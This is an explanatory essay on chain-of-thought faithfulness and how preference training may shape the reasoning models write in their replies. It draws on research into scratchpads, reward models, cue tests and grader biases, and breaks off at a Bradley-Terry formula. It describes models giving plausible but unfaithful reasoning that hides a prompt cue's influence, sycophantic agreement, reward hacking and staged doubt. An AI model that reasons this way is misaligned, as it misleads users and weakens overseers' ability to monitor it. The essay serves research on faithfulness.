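# Reasoning written in a model's replies, and what preference training does to it

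## Replies, scratchpads and what training grades

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes out intermediate steps can therefore build on them, and on many problems this improves its answers. These written steps are called its chain of thought. When they are part of the reply the user receives, as when a chatbot shows how it worked out a sum, they are called in-reply reasoning. Other systems write the steps in a scratchpad, a separate stretch of text that comes before the reply.

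Developers also train chat models on preferences. Graders compare replies, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. If the reasoning is part of the reply, graders judge it too, so training favours reasoning that reads well. Such reasoning may no longer show how the model reached its answer. This matters to users, who may trust an answer because of the reasoning, and to developers and researchers, who read it to find out what the model is doing.

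### From research scratchpads to thinking text

The scratchpad came first, in *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021). Language models of the time did long addition badly when they had to produce the sum in one go, so the researchers trained models to write the schoolbook procedure between a pair of markers, and then the sum. For 29 + 57, the working had a line for 9 + 7, giving 6 and carrying 1, then a line for 2 + 5 plus the carried 1, giving 8. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine and ten digits, while models with one did better the larger they were. The researchers supplied the correct steps and trained the models to reproduce them, without using anyone's preferences, so the working was itself the target of training.

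In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got large models to write their reasoning in the answer itself, without training them to do so. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps written out before the conclusion, and the models followed the pattern. When the researchers asked for the reasoning after the answer instead, Google's LaMDA model did about as well as with no reasoning. They described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but acknowledged that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

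Even the examples turned out to be unnecessary. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to the start of the answer, and the score of a model from OpenAI's InstructGPT family on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The score is now only of historical interest, but the phrase became a standard way to get chat assistants to write out their reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues used it on an assistant that had been through preference training. The reasoning they collected averaged four sentences, about as long as the explanation a helpful person might give.

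The scratchpad then returned, much longer, in systems such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) calls these systems reasoning models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI used a template that asks for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). During training, it allowed outputs of up to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later.

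People use the terms "scratchpad" and "chain of thought" in different ways. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a scratchpad from chain of thought because a scratchpad stores results for later steps to reuse. For questions about training, it is more useful to define chain of thought broadly, as any reasoning the model writes in words, whether in a scratchpad or elsewhere.

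### How preference training works

The best-known recipe is the one Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to build InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, had them write examples of good replies, and trained the model to imitate these examples before starting preference training.

First, the model produces four to nine replies to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, which is a second language model altered to output a single number instead of text. It takes in the prompt and a reply, and training adjusts it until preferred replies tend to get the higher number. In the last step, the original model writes replies to new prompts, the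 reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began, because the reward model only approximates human preferences, and enough training against it will produce replies that score well because of its errors.

The reward model gives the whole response a single score, which covers any reasoning written in the reply. If the response holds five lines of working and a one-line conclusion, all six lines affect the score, and the contractors who ranked similar replies had no separate box for rating the working. Their judgements were also not very exact, since they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. During training they prioritised helpfulness, but for the final evaluations Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

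In preference training, a model can grade responses in place of people. To train its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek-AI kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear margin.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed copy of the starting model. The method still compares whole replies, including any reasoning written in them.

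Outcome-based reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs questions whose answers a program can check, and it rewards the answer without regard to the reasoning text. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek-AI used mathematics problems with a definite result and programming problems with test cases. The model produced 16 outputs per question. One rule checked whether each final answer was right, another checked that the tags were in place, and training favoured the outputs that scored above their group's average. DeepSeek-AI didn't use learned reward models at this stage because it had found that they invite reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task any better. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning, which was not graded for style, also grew longer and began to double back, as in one solution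 that breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait."

The word "outcome" may cause confusion here. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines an outcome-level reward by its timing, with no reward until the last token and then one value for the complete response. Apart from the drift penalty, the InstructGPT reward also fits that definition, since the reward model scores only finished responses. The distinction here between preference training and outcome-based training is instead about which text the reward depends on, because the InstructGPT reward model scores every line of the response and an answer checker does not.

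### Faithful and plausible reasoning

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on separating two things people want from an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. A faithful one accurately represents the process by which the model reached its result, so a faithful chain of thought states the factors that actually produced the answer. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending and believes its explanation gives the real basis for the prediction. In that situation, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind.

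They also argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading. A person who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility. The contractor who ranks two replies can check the arithmetic and spot a missing step, but she can't tell from the text whether those steps produced the answer.

Because explanations simplify, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought need not report every internal computation, provided it gives all the causally important factors and how they fit together. They say a step plays no part in reaching the conclusion if it could be negated without changing that conclusion, and they consider the reasoning a rationalization if the conclusion rests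 on something else. They would also like the logic to be sound, though they grant that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully.

Two more terms describe what the reasoning is for. Exploratory working is reasoning that a model writes to find the answer, so its conclusion could still change. Persuasive justification is reasoning that the model selects or writes to make a reader accept a conclusion. Lanham and colleagues roughly tested whether the conclusion was still open by cutting the reasoning off partway and asking for the answer immediately. Having the complete reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on easy school science questions, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems. Reasoning that comes after the conclusion is fixed is called post-hoc. It might still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues point out, but there is less reason to expect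 it.

### The cue test

Nobody can directly observe a model's true reasons, so researchers supply one by adding a cue, a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer. They then check whether the model follows the cue and whether it says so. Chua and Evans describe the method in two steps, which an invented question can illustrate.

Suppose a researcher asks a model which planet has the shorter day, (A) Jupiter or (B) Saturn. The model picks A, which is right. The researcher then asks again with an extra sentence at the top: "A retired astronomer thinks the answer is B." This time the model picks B. Nothing else in the prompt has changed, so the added sentence very probably caused the switch.

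The second step is to look at the reasoning that came with B. It might read, "Jupiter seems to turn faster, but the astronomer chose Saturn, and I should defer to that," or it might read, "Saturn is the less dense of the two and spins more quickly, so its day is shorter." The second argument is plausible in the sense above, because a reader who had not seen the plain version of the question might well accept it. It is also unfaithful, because it leaves out the astronomer's choice, which decided the answer.

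Repeating the test over many questions gives a disclosure rate, which is the share of cue-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue's influence. If the cue changes 40 of 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges its influence in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. Chua and Evans use another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the influence. They instruct it to count only reasoning that makes clear the answer would have been different without the cue, so repeating the astronomer's opinion is not enough.

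One weakness of this method is that models sometimes change their answers without a planted cue. This happened around 1% to 5% of the time in Chua and Evans's checks, whereas their cues changed the reasoning models' answers in roughly 10% to 30% of cases. When a cue is weak, some of the changes attributed to it may have other causes. The tasks are also artificial, and a model that mentions a planted cue about an astronomer may be less likely to mention influences that no researcher put there. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can also overstate unfaithfulness. That seems right as far as it goes, because a chain of thought can omit the cue and still report other steps that affected the answer. But the test is easy to run and has a known right answer, which few other measures of faithfulness can offer.

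### Where the reasoning sits, and whether its text counts

Where a model writes its reasoning and whether training grades that reasoning are separate questions, though much discussion assumes that reasoning in a reply is graded and reasoning in a scratchpad is not. The two are easy to confuse because the chat models of 2022 to 2024 reasoned in their replies and had reward models scoring those replies in full, while R1-Zero reasoned in a scratchpad and had its answers checked by rule. Comparing an ordinary chat model with a reasoning model therefore means changing both the place of the reasoning and its grading, along with much else about the training. Chua and Evans suspect that the grading explains much of the difference, but they call their evidence for this indirect.

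The two variables can come apart, and the table gives a case for each combination.

| | A reward depends on the reasoning text | No reward depends on the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning in the reply** | InstructGPT: the reward model of Ouyang and colleagues scores the whole response, including any working | An invented case: a chat model shows its working in the reply, and a program checks only the final number |
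| **Reasoning in a scratchpad** | DeepSeek-R1: the harmlessness reward of DeepSeek-AI covers the reasoning as well as the reply | DeepSeek-R1-Zero: rules check the final answer and the presence of the tags |

A single model can belong in more than one cell, because each reward can grade different text, and R1 had several rewards. For helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI scored only the final summary shown to the user, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. For harmlessness, it scored both the reasoning and the summary. It also rewarded R1 for keeping its scratchpad to one language, because R1-Zero, whose reasoning text it had deliberately left ungraded, had mixed English and Chinese in a way that people found hard to read. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek-AI kept it for readability.

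Training on examples can also shape a scratchpad, without any rewards. Nye and colleagues trained directly on the text of the working. Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style, so its scratchpad could have picked up a reader-friendly manner before any grader scored it.

Whether users can see the scratchpad is also separate from whether training grades it. DeepSeek-AI released the R1 series publicly, so anyone who runs one of the models can read its reasoning, but the release had no bearing on which rewards covered that text. A company could also show users only the reply while a reward model scores every line of the scratchpad in training. A user who learns that the reasoning is hidden therefore learns nothing about how the company trained it. Visibility and training both matter to an overseer,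 meaning a person or program that watches a model for misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect properties of a model's behaviour from what the overseer can observe. It suffers if the overseer can't read the scratchpad or if training has made the scratchpad less informative.

Training can change reasoning even when the reasoning isn't graded. When R1-Zero got an answer right, the update made the whole output more likely, including the reasoning, so the reasoning changed during training even though no reward depended on how it read. Something similar can happen when the reward is a preference score on the reply alone. Any resulting change in the scratchpad is called feedback spillover.

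## Exploratory working and persuasive justification

Whether such a change matters depends on what the reasoning is for. Exploratory working differs from persuasive justification in whether the conclusion could still change as the model writes, and in whether the text was selected for its effect on a reader.

Training can select text for an effect without the model intending that effect. Biologists describe the functions of traits without assuming intentions, and Mercier and Sperber do the same in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), which proposes that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. They define a trait's function as an effect that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. This definition also applies to training. If graders gave higher scores to replies with confident reasoning because they found it convincing, and training therefore made such reasoning more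 common, then convincing graders is one of its functions, whatever goes on inside the model.

Both questions can be tested, at least in principle. A researcher can test whether the conclusion is open by altering a step, letting the model continue from there many times, and counting how often the answer changes. To test whether readers' tastes shaped the text, she would have to train copies of the model with different graders and compare the copies' reasoning on the same problems, which is expensive and requires control of the training. A passage can pass both tests, since the same lines may work out a sum and please the reader, or it can fail both.

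### One question answered two ways

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot how to get 52 pupils and 5 adults to a museum. A 49-seat coach costs £400, a 16-seat minibus costs £150, and the train costs £9 a head. She adds that she is leaning towards the coach. A reply that works the problem out as it goes might read as follows, with italics for whatever will be missing from the other version:

> *One coach at £400 would be cheapest, but it has 49 seats and there are 57 of you.* A coach and a minibus give 65 seats for £550. *The train would cost 57 × £9 = £513, which saves £37. I don't know how far the station is from the museum, though, and with 52 pupils a long walk could matter more than the money. You are leaning towards the coach, and saving £37 is not enough reason to change that.* I recommend booking the coach and the minibus.

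A reply that justifies the same recommendation might read:

> I recommend booking a coach and a minibus. Together they have 65 seats, enough for all 57 of you, and cost £550. They can take you door to door, so you won't have to keep 52 pupils together on a station platform.

The justification leaves out an abandoned attempt (the single coach), a fact that counted against the recommendation (the cheaper train), a doubt about the walk, and the teacher's own leaning, which decided the matter. She may well prefer this version because it is shorter and easier to act on. But it gives her no reason to mention that the station is next door to the museum, which might have changed the advice.

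The two replies also differ in how they depend on the facts. If the train cost £4 a head, the total would be £228, and a reply that compared the prices would probably have recommended it. The justification doesn't mention the fare, so its wording could stay the same.

### What the distinction leaves open

Everything in the justification is true, and exploratory working can contain mistakes, so the distinction between them does not depend on truth. A model that multiplied 57 by 9 wrongly, and recommended the train because of the error, would still have been exploring, though badly.

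Tidiness is also a poor guide to whether written reasoning is exploratory working or persuasive justification. The models that Nye and colleagues trained wrote out schoolbook addition with no false starts, and they needed those steps to get the sum right.

The position of the reasoning gives better evidence, though mostly when the reasoning comes after the answer. A model writes its reply in order, so reasoning that follows an answer can't have helped produce it, although it might lead the model to retract it. Reasoning that comes before the answer may not have helped either, because the model may in effect have settled on the answer before writing the first step. Researchers can sometimes detect such an answer in the network's internal activity.

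Faithful reasoning can also persuade. "The coach costs only £37 more and you prefer it, so take it" reports the deciding factor and is also fairly persuasive. An older distinction from psychology is closer to the one between exploratory working and persuasive justification. Kunda (1990) separated the motive to reach an accurate conclusion, whatever it is, from the motive to reach a particular one. The two distinctions still differ, because a person can reason towards the conclusion she wants with no reader in mind, and a model's text can persuade without the model wanting anything.

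### Hard cases

A mathematician may spend a week on false starts and then write up a one-page proof. Mercier and Sperber repeat the philosopher Gilbert Harman's warning against confusing the steps of an inference, which cause one another over time, with the steps of an argument, which are logically related. The written proof is an argument that the mathematician arranged to convince readers of the theorem, so it counts as persuasive justification. That is fine, because readers can check each step, and the theorem follows however she found it. DeepSeek-R1's closing summary of a long scratchpad can be just as legitimate. The problem arises when a reader relies on something the text can't establish. The teacher can check that 65 is more than 57, but she can't check from the justification alone that the chatbot left out nothing important.

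Staged doubt is harder to classify. If graders like humility, training could teach a model to write "Wait, let me double-check that" and then confirm what it has just said. The phrase would look exploratory, but the model would have learned it because it pleased graders. Counting how often the answer changes after such phrases would help classify them, since doubt that never affects the answer is only for show.

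Yet even reasoning written only to persuade may affect the model's answer, because the model's later words depend on its earlier ones. Mercier and Sperber describe an experiment by Koriat and colleagues with general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People who had to give reasons for their answers were as overconfident as people who gave none, presumably because they were already thinking of supporting reasons. Those who had to give reasons against their answers were much less overconfident, even though they raised the objections only because the experimenters asked. A model that writes objections because graders like them might likewise begin to act on them, and the passage would then be both exploratory and persuasive.

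A model may keep writing in its scratchpad after it has settled on an answer, even with no grader or reader to please. Asked for 2 + 2, a reasoning model may still write at length because training has made it do so by default. This text isn't persuasive justification, and it may not be working either. Lanham and colleagues found that the full reasoning rarely changed the answer on easy science questions, but a check that corrects three answers in a hundred may still be worth making. Whether a conclusion "could still change" is therefore better judged over many similar problems, and the text is idle if none of the answers ever changes.

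The last case affects how to interpret the cue test. When a model switches its answer to Saturn because of an astronomer's opinion and then writes about Saturn's density, it may be justifying a decision it has already made, or the cue may have biased its reasoning throughout. As it writes, a model repeatedly selects which fact to bring up, what to conclude from it and whether to go back. A cue might raise the chance of a sentence that favours the suggested answer from 5% to 10%. Over many sentences, this slight bias can be enough to lead the reasoning to that answer. The sentences then help produce the answer, even though the cue influenced which ones appeared and the model never mentions the cue.

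This view also offers an innocent explanation for why models leave hints unmentioned. A model trained to get answers right tends to write what helps it do that, such as intermediate results, recalled facts and corrections. Repeating a hint that is already in the prompt seldom helps. When models do mention a hint, it is often because the hint, such as a professor's opinion, gives them a reason to reconsider.

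Researchers tested the idea on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. They collected reasoning that had reached a wrong answer by following a hint it didn't mention. They pasted its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, varying how many they included, and had the model continue 100 times from each cutoff. Across thirty problems, the model tended to reach the wrong answer more often when more sentences were pasted. Since the new prompt had no hint, the pasted sentences themselves must have led the model to the wrong answer.

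That is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. It is weaker evidence of steady nudging, because the researchers had picked reasoning that ended at the hinted answer, and almost any argument for B will push a model towards B when pasted elsewhere. They found more direct evidence of nudging in the sentences that pushed hardest towards the hinted answer, which also tended to be the ones the hint had made more likely. If the account is right, many unfaithful chains of thought are exploratory working with a hidden bias, and they become persuasive justification only if something also selected their sentences for a reader. The account can't cover every case, though, because reasoning doesn't lead the model to its answer if cutting it off makes no difference.

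### People who answer to an audience

Psychologists drew a similar distinction when studying people who expect to explain themselves. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and university tuition. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, and were told that this listener was liberal, that the listener was conservative, or nothing about the listener's views. Some people wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and others afterwards. Two coders scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how many sides of an issue a person recognised and how well she connected them.

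Among people who had not yet taken a position, those facing a listener with unknown views scored 2.05 on average, compared with 1.56 for the anonymous group. Among people who had already taken a position, those facing the unknown listener scored lower than the anonymous group, at 1.39 compared with 1.64. Expecting to explain their views made people more self-critical before they had taken a position and more one-sided afterward. Taking a position without an audience had no such effect, since the anonymous groups scored about the same whether they wrote before or after doing so.

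When people knew the listener's politics and wrote down their thoughts before stating their views, they shifted those views toward the listener's. The shift shrank considerably once Tetlock and colleagues accounted for the listed thoughts, so it seems to have come largely through people's thinking, much as a cue may work through a model's reasoning. However, the differences are modest on a seven-point scale, and complex views aren't necessarily correct.

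In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the large literature and asked when accountability reduces biases, amplifies them or has no effect. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives definitions from Tetlock's research: exploratory thought is an "evenhanded consideration of alternative points of view", and confirmatory thought is "a one-sided attempt to rationalize a particular point of view". According to Haidt, accountability encourages exploratory thought only when people learn about the audience before they form an opinion, don't know its views, and believe that it is well informed and interested in accuracy.

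Workplaces often fail to meet these conditions. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of several advertising agencies, professional staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement's copy. Having to answer to others sometimes led them to emphasise what those people would find acceptable, at the expense of the most accurate information.

If human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing, people should be one-sided when they produce arguments and fairer when they evaluate other people's. Mercier and Sperber cite the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 10% of people get it right alone, but about 80% did in experiments where they could argue in groups.

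Mercier and Sperber also argue that reasoning pushes people towards choices that are easy to defend. In an experiment by Simonson, people chose between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one. Adding a third beer that cost more than the second but was no better made people choose the second more often, and having to justify their choice strengthened the effect. None of this proves the evolutionary account, since these habits could have arisen in other ways. Mercier and Sperber also allow that reasoning may have more than one function.

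### Where the comparison with models fails

Tetlock's participants knew about their listener while they were thinking. Preference training can affect a model's reasoning even if nothing in the prompt mentions a grader, because the grader sees the reply afterwards and training then adjusts the model. The resulting habits persist in conversations that nobody grades. Telling a model in its prompt that a reviewer will read its reasoning is therefore a different experiment from training it on reviewers' preferences.

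It is also unclear whether the model's audience counts as known. The model never meets its graders, but thousands of their comparisons have shaped it, so it may resemble a person who knows her listener's views very well. However, graders disagree, as the InstructGPT contractors often did, which leaves some uncertainty about what will please them.

People can also think in private and tidy up their explanation after deciding. The mathematician has her notes, and the participants who listed their thoughts could keep others to themselves. A chat model without a scratchpad has to do its written working in the reply, where graders will judge it. The network does some computation before each word, but it has to write out any calculation too long for that. Lerner and Tetlock ask whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. When a model reasons in its reply, the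 two partly overlap, because a change to the text may also change the steps the answer depends on and make the answer wrong.

The success of groups at reasoning doesn't transfer easily to preference training either. Group members challenge one another until someone has to give up a mistaken answer, but a grader who ranks two finished replies normally can't question the model about what it left out. Models also learn from human writing before preference training, so a one-sided chain of thought may reflect habits in that writing. The research on people suggests effects to look for, but only experiments on models can show whether preference training causes them.

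### Signs of each kind

Exploratory working often contains failed attempts, results that later steps use, and second thoughts that change the answer. Persuasive justification often gives the conclusion early and lists only the points in its favour. These signs are not conclusive, because a clean proof can look like persuasive justification, and a model can learn to write false starts for show.

Word counts can't reliably distinguish exploratory reasoning from persuasive justification. The researchers who pasted reasoning between prompts found that "wait", "alternatively" and "maybe" appeared less often in reasoning written under a hint. A program given only word frequencies could tell hinted reasoning from unhinted reasoning 65% to 75% of the time, which is better than guessing. But it was detecting the influence of a hint, and a model influenced by a hint may still be exploring. If graders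 began to reward those words, they would be even weaker evidence of exploration.

Careful reading can also miss bad reasoning. In informal tests, the same researchers asked other models to find the flaw in hinted reasoning. Weaker models found no flaw, and stronger ones often agreed with the bad argument even though they could answer the question correctly on their own.

Changing the text or the problem gives firmer evidence. If changing a step changes the answer, the step probably influenced it, but persuasive prose can influence the model that writes it as well as the reader. If the answer stays the same, the step may have been a check that found no error. In the museum example, a recommendation that ignored the train fare would stay the same if the fare were lowered, but so might a sound recommendation if the walk from the station were long enough.

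Asking for the same explanation for a different reader doesn't settle the question either, because any considerate writer adapts to her audience. Comparing models trained with and without a reward on the reasoning text comes closest to showing how graders' tastes have changed that text. But the comparison only shows a tendency over many replies, so the teacher can't use it to determine whether the remark about the station platform helped the chatbot decide or was included to persuade her.

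## Why grading whole replies favours persuasion

The case for expecting graders' tastes to shape a model's reasoning rests on five premises:

1. Graders see the text of a reply and nothing of how the model produced it.
2. They tend to prefer text that is confident, tidy and agreeable.
3. Checking a reply takes time and effort, so they often judge it without checking.
4. A model can often change the reasoning it states while keeping its answer.
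5. Training is strong enough to exploit this freedom.

If all five premises hold, preference training on whole replies will move the reasoning in those replies towards what graders find convincing. The reasoning may still be faithful afterwards, but the training will have done nothing to keep it faithful. This doesn't require unusually careless graders. Most of the premises hold only to some degree, though, so the effect is a tendency, and its size depends on the task, the graders and the training.

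### Graders see only the text

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) point out in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that a reward model or a human judge receives only text, and so can't tell whether an explanation matches the process behind the answer. If x is the prompt, c the reasoning in the reply and a the answer, the reward is a function r(x, c, a). Let z be whatever actually produced the answer, such as the astronomer's opinion in the question about Jupiter and Saturn. Faithfulness is a relation between c and z, but z is not an input to r.

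Suppose two models write the same reply, word for word, which answers "Saturn" and explains that Saturn is less dense and therefore spins faster. One model followed the astronomer, while the other applied a false rule it had learned, that less dense planets spin faster. Only the second model's explanation is faithful, but both replies earn the same reward because they are identical. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls faithful and fabricated reasoning "reward-equivalent" when an evaluator scores them alike.

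Training can therefore favour faithfulness only where it changes the text in a way graders like. When a cue caused the answer, graders may well dislike a reply that says so. Chua and Evans suggest that a reward model, which has no information that the cue changed the answer, may treat an honest mention of the cue as made up (a hallucination).

A careful grader can sometimes guess the cause, because she can see the astronomer's opinion in the prompt and a wrong answer that matches it looks suspicious. But she can't compare that answer with one from a run without the cue, as a researcher running the cue test can. Ferreira and colleagues added this kind of information to the reward model's input, which helped in their controlled settings, but ordinary preference training doesn't supply it.

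### Confident, tidy and agreeable replies

Tone affects how good, and even how accurate, people think a reply is. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the replies, another marked errors and a third rated assertiveness. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

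That figure doesn't prove that tone drives the ratings, since good answers may sound more assertive. The errors that crowdworkers marked are better evidence. The researchers carefully checked a sample of the replies themselves and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive ones. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in the cautious replies than in replies with no instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious replies tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

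Reward models can also favour confident replies. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took replies from a standard test set for reward models and made two copies of each, identical except that one ended with a confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently rated the confident copy higher, even for replies that the test set marked as the worse of a pair. Leng and colleagues also found that chat models claimed high confidence more often after preference training than before it.

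The early evidence on agreement is more mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies in terms of 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the probability that people preferred a reply. No feature shifted that probability by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also tended to prefer truthful replies.

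Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the model compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and a truthful reply that corrected the user. When the correction came without an explanation, the agreeing reply won 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually won, although the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts. The results suggest that including reasons can raise a reply's reward, whether or not they are the model's real reasons.

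Developers have long since replaced the models in these studies, but newer reward models still show much of the same bias towards confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to a wrong answer that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the right answer was hedged this way, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer correctly. The reward models then favoured the user's suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

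Some biases do differ between older and newer reward models. The oldest of the five favoured long-winded replies, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to score a short wrong answer above a long right one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on tidiness. The researchers rewrote replies to exaggerate one feature at a time and found that models preferred the more structured version, such as one with a numbered list, 89.5% of the time. People share this preference to some extent. In a sample of the data used to train the reward models, when only one of two replies had a list-like structure, human graders chose the one with that structure 65.5% of the time. People were about evenly split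 on the flattering rewrites, but general-purpose language models used as graders preferred them roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing human graders with models can therefore add a bias that people didn't have.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best reason to doubt that graders favour agreement. The researchers used a language model to judge how far replies in three sets of human comparisons validated the user. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which contains comparisons made by people in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as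 when the user was right.

There were exceptions. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Graders' preference for agreement therefore seems to depend heavily on who they are and what they think their job is. This part of the premise is better treated as true of some graders on some questions.

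People may not always prefer confidence, either. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study in which people trusted a system more, and were more satisfied with it, when it expressed uncertainty appropriately than when it was overconfident, so well-judged doubt could please graders too. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), however, participants judged messages from a partner who was placing pieces in a puzzle. Hedged messages reduced the average rating for correctness from 77.6 to 56.1 out of 100, but they also reduced the share of wrong moves that participants accepted from 78.3% to 36.4%. The participants weren't choosing between replies, but a grader who was might well have marked down the hedged reply, even though it was more useful for catching mistakes.

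### The cost of checking

This would matter little if graders checked every claim, because unsupported confidence would then count against a reply. But some faults are much harder to check than others. In an earlier part of their study, Hosking and colleagues had several crowdworkers look for the same errors and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.94 on whether a model had refused a request and 0.64 on whether a reply contained a factual error. Refusals also lowered overall quality scores far more than factual errors did.

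Graders can judge a reply's accuracy from a general impression, without checking any facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a reply that a model had written for a completely different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these replies as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

Developers could pay for better grading by hiring specialists, training them and giving them more time. In the human part of the misconception study, Sharma and colleagues didn't let crowdworkers use the internet or other ways of checking facts, and the crowdworkers became less reliable at preferring the truth as the misconceptions got harder. Better-equipped graders would presumably have done better.

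Expert graders can penalize false reasoning, but they won't catch a true argument that played no part in the model's choice of answer. A planetary scientist would reject the claim that Saturn's low density makes it spin faster. But if the astronomer in the prompt had recommended the right answer, and the model had followed him and then given a correct textbook argument, she would have found nothing to reject. Training may also make mistakes harder for evaluators to spot, which is a separate problem that researchers have studied.

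### Different reasoning for the same answer

Graders' tastes have more room to shape the reasoning because changing it often doesn't change the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that removing the reasoning seldom changed the answer to easy science questions, so a model could presumably have reached many of those answers with quite different reasoning. The reasoning in the museum example could also vary without changing the answer, since both replies recommended a coach and a minibus.

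When a model produces several replies to a prompt, some may give the same answer with different explanations. Preference training makes whichever explanation graders prefer more likely, so the model can become more persuasive without anyone asking it to.

On difficult problems, a model may not be able to change its reasoning so freely. Reasoning mattered far more on the algebra problems that Lanham and colleagues used, and Chua and Evans suggest that models struggle with logical steps they haven't written down. If so, a model that dropped its working to please graders would make more mistakes. This is a serious exception, but it protects only the sentences that help produce the answer, such as the sums in a calculation. A model can often leave out a remark that it is unsure, or that an astronomer's opinion swayed its answer, without affecting the result.

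### From a mild preference to a strong habit

The usual way to turn graders' choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Let y stand for a whole reply, so that it includes both c and a. The model gives each reply a score, and the chance that a grader prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

> P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

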